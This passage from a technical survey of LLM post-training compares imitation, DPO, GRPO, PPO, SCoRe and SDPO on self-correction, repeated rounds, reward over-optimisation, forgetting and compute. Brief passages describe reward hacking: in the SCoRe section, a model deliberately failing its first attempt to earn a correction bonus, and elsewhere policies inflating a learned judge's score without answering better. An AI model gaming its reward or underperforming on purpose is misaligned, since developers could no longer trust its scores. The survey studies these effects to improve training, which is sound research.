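Programming tests show the effect of outdated drafts. Training a Gemini 1.0 Pro model by imitation raised its success rate at repairing a fixed set of another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the imitation-trained model revised its own programs on a different benchmark, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe-trained model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

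Even with fresh drafts, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to improve its first attempt and then repeat it, which earns full reward whenever the first attempt is right. SCoRe discourages this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ to the second attempt's reward, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, fixing a mistake adds 2 and spoiling a right answer subtracts 2.

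A large bonus could also train the model to get its first attempt wrong so that it can correct it. At $\alpha=2$, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right attempts earn 2. Kumar and colleagues' results show little sign of this on mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy fell from 64.4% to 58.4% when the model was trained to imitate successful corrections in the second stage instead of using reinforcement learning.

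### Reinforcement learning on the revision

Some newer methods bring the revision back into reinforcement learning to improve the first answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer a prompt, then revise its answer using a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B. They then trained the model to produce the revision from the original prompt.

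In theory, multiplying each update by $W$ corrects for the model having written the revision after seeing a critique. But the average of $W$ over possible revisions is 1, so if almost all revisions have a tiny $W$, a few rare ones must have enormous weights, and a practical number of samples gives a very noisy estimate. Song and colleagues therefore drop the weight. This leaves an imitation update multiplied by an advantage, which is biased but much steadier. In their tests, PPO-style clipping of the ratio made training unstable and gave worse results.

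Song and colleagues also changed the baseline from the average score of the revisions in a group, which GRPO would use, to the average score of the first drafts. If critiques make 95% of revisions correct, all eight revisions in a group are correct 66% of the time. GRPO's baseline would produce no update from those groups, even if the model still fails without a critique. With the first-draft baseline, each correct revision has an advantage of 0.7 when 30% of the drafts are correct.

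They measured accuracy on the first attempt, with no critique:

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on drafts and revisions | Training on revisions with the new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Binary Matrix puzzle | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Shortest Path puzzle | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| Math500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |

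Rewarding revisions as answers to the longer prompt usually did little to improve the first attempt, with one striking exception. Training the model to write the revisions from the original prompt helped on every task, though only slightly on mathematics. Imitating only the correct revisions did worse than the full method on both tasks where Song and colleagues compared the two, which suggests that the baseline and the failed revisions were useful.

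The large critic probably contributed some of the gain, because results were worse when Song and colleagues replaced its critique with a sentence stating only whether the draft was correct. They also trained the model to predict the critique alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, without imitating any revision. The model scored 88.0% on Knights and Knaves and 56.7% on Math500, so the critique can itself be a useful training target. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) likewise trains online on both first answers and critique-guided revisions, and reports better results across eight reasoning tasks than supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from scores alone.

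### Using the feedback without writing a revision

It is also possible to train on what the model would have changed, without having it write the revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their method SDPO, though it is unrelated to DPO. The policy writes an answer from the prompt alone. The same model then reads the prompt with feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from the same group of samples, and computes the probability of every possible next token along the original answer. In this role the model is the "self-teacher". Training moves the policy towards the self-teacher's probabilities:

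$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}=\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $f$ is the feedback and the update treats the second distribution as fixed. Each possible token $v$ has an advantage equal to the logarithm of its probability with feedback divided by its probability without.

In one of the paper's examples, a program should list the numbers up to but not including $n$, and the model wrote a range ending at $n+1$. Suppose that after "n" the policy gives "+" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 8%, and that the feedback changes these to 20% and 75%. The advantages are −1.5 for "+" and +2.2 for the bracket. Elsewhere in the program, the distributions with and without the feedback nearly agree, so little changes. The samples are fresh because the policy has just written them from the prompt alone, yet the update is as detailed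 as a correction. GRPO would have given every token in the failed program the same negative advantage.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems and compared SDPO with GRPO and with imitation of the self-teacher's successful answers:

| Training | Programming problems | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| Imitating the self-teacher's answers | 42.7% | 41.4% |
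| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4% |

This is one of the most direct comparisons of ways to use feedback, but it has two limitations. The initial self-teacher wrote all the answers used for imitation, while SDPO's samples and feedback were updated during training, so the six-point gap includes the benefit of more current data. The models were also evaluated on the problems they trained on, though with additional hidden tests. The scores therefore show how well each method masters a set of problems, and are weaker evidence of how well it handles new ones.

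When the self-teacher's prompt contained the error message and a correct solution, the trained policy reached 48.3%. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered this to 44.5%. Before training, adding it also tripled how often the self-teacher's answer led to the same test output as the attempt. Staying close to the failed attempt makes a clean pair for DPO, but here it discouraged the model from considering other approaches.

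SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models. The self-teacher also needs to change slowly. When it always used the policy's latest weights, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen self-teacher and 50.6% for one that stayed close to its starting point. Hübotter and colleagues also tested science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct solution from the same group. They report an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher in three of the ten comparisons.

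*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies the same method to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as feedback. Training on about 14,000 unfiltered conversations did not cause widespread harm, whereas Jin, Xu and colleagues got weak results from unfiltered rewrites. A message irrelevant to the previous answer should barely change the self-teacher's probabilities, so the model should learn little from it. The gains on 7-billion-parameter Olmo models were consistent but often modest.

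### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments trains the same model with imitation, DPO and PPO on the same revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues and Jin, Xu and colleagues compared imitation with learning from pairs, but not with PPO. Song and colleagues and Hübotter and colleagues compared imitation with online reinforcement learning, but not with DPO. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) used all three methods on one dataset, but its data are preferred and rejected search steps, not drafts and revisions. It also updated all the weights under PPO but only small added adapters under imitation and DPO.

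A fair test would give every method the same prompts, drafts, critiques and revisions, and train PPO's reward model on the same draft–revision pairs. It would also need a version of DPO that collects new revisions as the policy changes. Otherwise, PPO could again do better only because it trains on fresh samples.

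## What happens, and what does it cost, when the method is repeated?

In theory, three perfect rounds with four samples per prompt equal best-of-64, but in practice the gains shrink quickly and often stop after four or five rounds. Damage from each round also carries over to the next. A later round can't select an answer that the model no longer produces, and a judge that is never updated repeats the same mistakes.

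The methods tend to fail in different ways when repeated. Supervised fine-tuning narrows the range of the model's answers and can make it lose skills. Under DPO, probabilities drift and answers often grow longer. PPO depends heavily on its settings, and it can raise a learned judge's score far beyond the point where the score tracks quality.

### Llama 2's successive versions

Meta trained five versions of its *Llama 2* chat model, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For each version, the most recent 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers per prompt, and the best available reward model scored them. Meta then trained the base model again on the highest-scoring answers. Up to V4, it used only this method. After that, it also ran PPO on the resulting model before sampling again.

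Up to and including V3, each version learned only from its predecessor's winning answers. V3 was better overall but worse at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Training restarted from the base model each time, so V3 had few other chances to learn a skill that V2's winning answers rarely showed. The developers then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. *Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem and clearly improved performance, but gives no figures. The developers noticed the loss by reading answers, so they may have missed other losses.

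Repeated training also changed the best sampling temperature. Temperature spreads out or sharpens next-token probabilities, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 1.3, for example, turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into about 84% and 16%. For a trained chat model, the best temperature was 1.2 to 1.3 when selecting among 10 to 100 answers. A developer who keeps the first round's temperature may therefore get too little variety in later rounds. Raising the temperature can't bring back answers that the model has almost entirely stopped writing, which is what happened to some answers when entropy collapsed in the RAFT++ runs.

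### Repeated DPO with an exact judge

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat for four rounds on the about 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers then made ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution. Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference model.

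| Round | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 17.5 |
| 2 | 78.0% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 81.1% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 81.6% | 0.5 |

Fresh samples explain part of the later gains. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. Pang and colleagues suggest that progress slowed because each round used the same problems. A better model also makes fewer mistakes to learn from. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, all 30 solutions are right 21% of the time, which leaves no wrong solution to form a pair. The researchers raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds to get more wrong solutions.

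Their loss combines the DPO loss with a term that trains the model to imitate the correct solution. Without the imitation term, first-round accuracy was 61.8% instead of 73.1%, and the correct solutions became less likely during training. Imitation alone reached 65.2%, so both parts of the loss helped.

The extra term does not always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added it to a repeated version of DPO for multi-step mathematics and got worse results, which the paper attributes to a collapse in the variety of the model's answers. Its strongest model had already had three passes of supervised fine-tuning, so more imitation may have added little and only narrowed the model's answers further. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw no benefit from an imitation term, in runs where the winners' probabilities had hardly fallen. The term therefore seems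 most useful when correct answers are losing probability, which developers can check during training.

### Repeated DPO with the model as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B judge its own answers. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of five. They then used DPO to train it on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores. In the second DPO round, the improved model both wrote and judged the answers.

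| | After fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

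The win rate doubled, but answers became 2.3 times as long, and the win rates are not corrected for length. In a small blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models by growing margins. Some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the win rates.

The model also became a slightly better judge, although the DPO rounds included no new grading examples. The test used ranked human answers from an existing dataset, so it doesn't show whether the model could recognise when its own answers, which were getting longer, had become too long. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary, since they tried only one setting and stopped after two rounds of DPO.

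*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding. Its premise is that a judge which stops improving gives feedback of limited value and encourages reward hacking, where the model scores higher without answering better. Meta-Rewarding adds a third role, in which the model grades its own judgements, and uses DPO to train both the answers and the judging. It also includes a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

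### Repeated imitation compared with repeated DPO

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) compared repeated imitation with repeated DPO on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They first fine-tuned three models on the solutions that came with each task. In every later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per problem. Repeated imitation trained on all the correct answers, repeated DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a third procedure alternated between the two.

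The table gives the best accuracy each procedure reached in any round of the mathematics tasks. "Coverage" is the share of correct answers among those sampled from the fine-tuned model on the test problems.

| Model and task | Coverage | After fine-tuning | Imitation | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 40% | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 63% | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
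| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 80% | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MATH | 17% | 5.9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 14% | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 28% | 15.3 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 17.7 |

Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Wu and colleagues propose using imitation when coverage is 50% or less, and DPO or alternation when it is higher. This rule fits 11 of their 12 combinations of model and task. The exception is Mistral on MATH, where alternation worked best despite low coverage. But the researchers derived the rule from these same results and picked the best round by test accuracy, so the rule still needs testing on new tasks.

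Using Mistral-7B, the researchers then examined effects that accuracy doesn't measure. Under all three procedures, answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations, though DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than imitation. The researchers also gave the fine-tuned model up to 64 tries at each problem that a later model newly solved, and it solved nearly all of them. Later rounds had therefore mostly made correct answers that the model could already produce more likely, which is what training on selected samples should do. This is a drawback when the aim is to solve problems that the starting model can't.

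Training on GSM8K also changed accuracy on algebra problems from MATH, which the later rounds did not use. Repeated imitation and alternation lowered it considerably. Repeated DPO raised average accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

### Over-optimising a learned judge

In those mathematics experiments, a program could always recognise a correct final answer. With a learned judge, repeated optimisation leads to over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used best-of-n or PPO to optimise the smaller models' scores.

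Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

In each formula, the constant $a$ sets the early gains and the constant $b$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces them. Both constants differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

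For example, suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, where the divergence is 6.25, and falls back to its starting level by $d=5$. If $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ for PPO, the gold score peaks at $d=4.5$, where the divergence is about 20, and returns to its starting level by $d=12.2$. Meanwhile, the smaller reward model's score keeps rising.

PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, because some of the changes it makes to the policy don't affect the reward. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against the smaller reward model's scores, PPO's gold scores were lower than best-of-n's at first but reached a higher peak.

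Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping PPO early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The PPO formula fitted the win rates of DPO and related methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the loss for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the shortcuts these methods can learn.

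Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO's built-in limit on drift from the reference model weakens. Near the reference model, the DPO loss contains a penalty on the squared gap between the two answers' log-ratios. If the current policy writes the answers, reducing this penalty has the same effect as reducing the KL divergence. With stored answers, this holds only while the policy is close to the reference model. If training makes both answers in a pair 20 times less likely than they were under the reference model, their log-ratios fall equally, so the gap and the penalty are both zero even though the policy now writes something else.

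Their remedy is to weight each stored pair by how likely the current policy is to write both answers, relative to the reference model, and to limit extreme weights. The pair in the example would have a weight of 1/400 before that limit is applied. Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation, particularly when the KL constraint is weak. The weights can reduce the influence of outdated pairs, but they can't provide judgements of the policy's new answers.

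The safe distance also depends on how many preferences the judge has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more optimisation brings no further benefit and can do harm. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, and that of 100 million is 18.4. Doubling the useful divergence therefore takes the square of the original number of comparisons, and raises the gain by only about 41%.

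Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy, but not PPO. The theory assumes that the pairs were chosen without knowledge of the answers' quality. It therefore shows the limits of reusing one set of preferences in every round, but doesn't cover a judge that learns from comparisons of each new model's answers.

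### Long runs of PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO sample throughout training, so a longer run replaces extra rounds. Poor settings can spoil the run from the start, as happened with Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO on programming problems. Even a stable run can make the model's answers less varied. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K for two passes with GRPO. Average single-answer accuracy rose, but in 15 of 18 comparisons the trained model was worse than the original at solving a problem within 16 tries, and also within 32. In those cases, a second cycle of best-of-16 would have had less to select from.

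GRPO is better at enforcing rules that a program can check. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two loudspeaker settings. For each value of $\beta$, the table shows how often the output had the required format on an unfamiliar type of request.

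| β | GRPO, 0.5 billion | GRPO, 1.5 billion | DPO, 0.5 billion | DPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

The first row, which looks the most dramatic, is the hardest to interpret because the standard DPO loss is always log 2 at $\beta=0$, which gives the model nothing to learn from. The other rows are better evidence that offline DPO can damage a format. GRPO had a direct advantage because every badly formatted sample received a reward of −1, whereas DPO trained only on fixed pairs. DPO also damaged the larger model's formatting under the strongest constraint, so a high $\beta$ is not a reliable remedy.

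Stylianou and colleagues got their best result by running DPO after GRPO. For the larger model, this raised the score for matching listeners' preferences from 0.52 to 0.60 in one configuration. But the extra DPO stage lowered the score in three of the five configurations tested. They tested a single training sequence on a narrow task, not repeated rounds.

### Forgetting other skills

Training on one task can weaken abilities that the task doesn't use. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, at equal performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. Forgetting closely tracked the trained model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task.

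Fresh samples seemed to matter more than negative gradients for limiting forgetting. An online method that only reinforced correct answers forgot roughly as little as GRPO, while an offline method that also made worse answers less likely forgot roughly as much as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that imitating the policy's own fresh answers is safer than imitating another writer's. It doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its skills, since *Llama 2*'s rhyming got worse even though V3's training answers came from the previous version of the same model.

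### Keeping later rounds useful

Refreshing the judge deals with over-optimisation most directly. Gao and colleagues extended their PPO formula to $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$ and each using a reward model trained on new preferences:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

In the earlier PPO example, the gold score peaked at 1.79. Splitting the same distance into two rounds, with a new judge for the second, would raise the score to 3.03. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. It must fail for large $k$, since it predicts unlimited gains. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, but it shows why a new judge can help more than extra training against an old one.

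*Llama 2*'s developers followed this approach, retraining their reward models on people's comparisons of answers from the latest versions. They eventually collected about 1.4 million comparisons. They also checked progress with a second reward model trained on other data, and saw no sign that their main reward-model scores had stopped tracking quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and larger datasets gave better gold scores. Making four passes over the same preferences gave no better gold score than making one, but a single pass over four times as many preferences gave a much better score.

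Pooling the winning answers from all earlier rounds helps the model keep old skills, and it takes little extra work if the developer has saved them. However, the older answers are less on-policy and may be worse than the current model's. Pooling therefore suits imitation better than PPO, whose updates rely on recent samples.

Updating the reference model after each round allows progress that a fixed one would penalize, but the divergence measured in each round then doesn't show the total drift. Suppose each of four rounds moves the policy a distance of 1.5, where distance is the square root of divergence. Each round's divergence from its own reference model is 2.25. If the distances add up, as Gao and colleagues assume, the total distance is 6 and the divergence from the original model is 36. This may be harmless with an exact judge, but developers using a learned judge should also measure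 the divergence from the original model.

Early stopping is the simplest safeguard. *Llama 2*'s developers ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, which played no part in training, compare its answers with those of the previous copy. An outside evaluator matters because over-optimisation doesn't show in the training judge's scores. The evaluation should also include tasks that training doesn't target and several tries per problem, since single-answer accuracy would have missed the losses Wu and colleagues found.

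### What has to fit in memory

The methods need different numbers of models during training. Memory use also depends on whether a model is learning. With the Adam optimiser and common mixed-precision settings, a model that is learning takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser data. A frozen model takes about 2. For models with 8 billion parameters, this gives:

| Method | Models that learn | Frozen models | Memory |
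|---|---|---|---|
| Best-sample imitation | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 288 GB |

These figures leave out the working memory for processing text, which can be large. Imitation and DPO also need the policy and the judge to produce their data, but both can run before training. DPO can also calculate the reference model's probabilities in advance, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. GRPO and PPO each need one fewer model when the judge is an automatic check.

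### The computation in one round

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes four 500-token answers to each of 10,000 prompts, for a total of 20 million tokens. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or $1.6\times10^{10}$ operations per token. Training on a token takes about three times as many.

Sampling therefore takes about $3.2\times10^{17}$ operations, and scoring with a reward model of the same size takes the same again. Imitation then trains on the 5 million tokens of the winning answers. DPO trains on 10 million tokens and runs the reference model on them. PPO trains both the policy and the value model on all 20 million, and runs the reference model on them too. In units of $10^{17}$ operations, the costs are:

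| Method | Sampling | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-sample imitation | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| DPO on the best and worst | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| GRPO on all answers | 3.2 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| PPO on all answers | 3.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 | 28.8 |

PPO therefore takes about 3.3 times as many operations as imitation, and DPO about 1.5 times as many. The count covers a single training pass over the answers. It excludes processing the prompts, the extra operations for attending to earlier tokens, training the reward model, and any separate passes to recompute probabilities. A second PPO pass over the same answers would add 19.2 units.

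The comparison depends on how many answers are sampled per prompt. With 16, sampling and scoring rise to 25.6 units, but imitation still trains on one answer and DPO on two. The total becomes 28.0 units for imitation and 32.0 for DPO, which is only 14% higher. PPO's total rises to 115.2 units if it trains on every answer.

An automatic check removes most of the work of scoring. Imitation then takes 5.6 units, about a third of GRPO's 16.0. This is close to what Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured for their largest model, although their setup differed in other ways.

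Even PPO uses little compute compared with repeated refinement at run time. For each query, best-of-4 generates three extra answers and scores all four, which takes about $5.6\times10^{13}$ additional operations. If the trained model matched best-of-4, one round of training would save as much compute as it used after about 16,000 queries with imitation, 23,000 with DPO and 51,000 with PPO. Real rounds fall short of best-of-4, so these are the most favourable figures.

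### Why sampling takes longer than the count suggests

A model can read all the tokens of a finished 500-token answer at once, but it has to write them one at a time. For each new token, the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory, which is 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. A processor that reads 3 terabytes a second takes 5.3 milliseconds to do this. If it performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. Generating many answers together lets them share each fetch, but memory limits how many fit, and the longest answer can delay the whole batch.

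Splitting a model across many machines can slow generation. While training the 70-billion-parameter *Llama 2*, the developers divided the weights among processors, which worked well for training but made generation about twenty times slower. They fixed this by assembling a complete copy of the weights on each machine before generation and deleting it afterwards. A PPO iteration took about 330 seconds on average, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations took about 18 to 37 hours.

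Measured differences between methods can therefore exceed the differences in operations. In *Tulu 3*, PPO took 14 times as many machine-hours as DPO, while the calculation above gives a ratio of 2.3 if DPO needs new samples and scores, and 4.5 if it can use stored pairs. Slow generation probably explains part of the gap, though the two *Tulu 3* runs also differed in their settings. DPO also takes less time when it avoids new samples, as the DP3O results showed.

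Another way to save time is to generate and train at the same time. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues used some processors to generate the next batch of answers with a slightly outdated policy while others trained on the previous batch. For Llama 3.1 8B, this made training on everyday instructions about 40% faster than alternating between the two steps, with the same final performance. Of the losses they tested, online DPO was the most robust to outdated samples.
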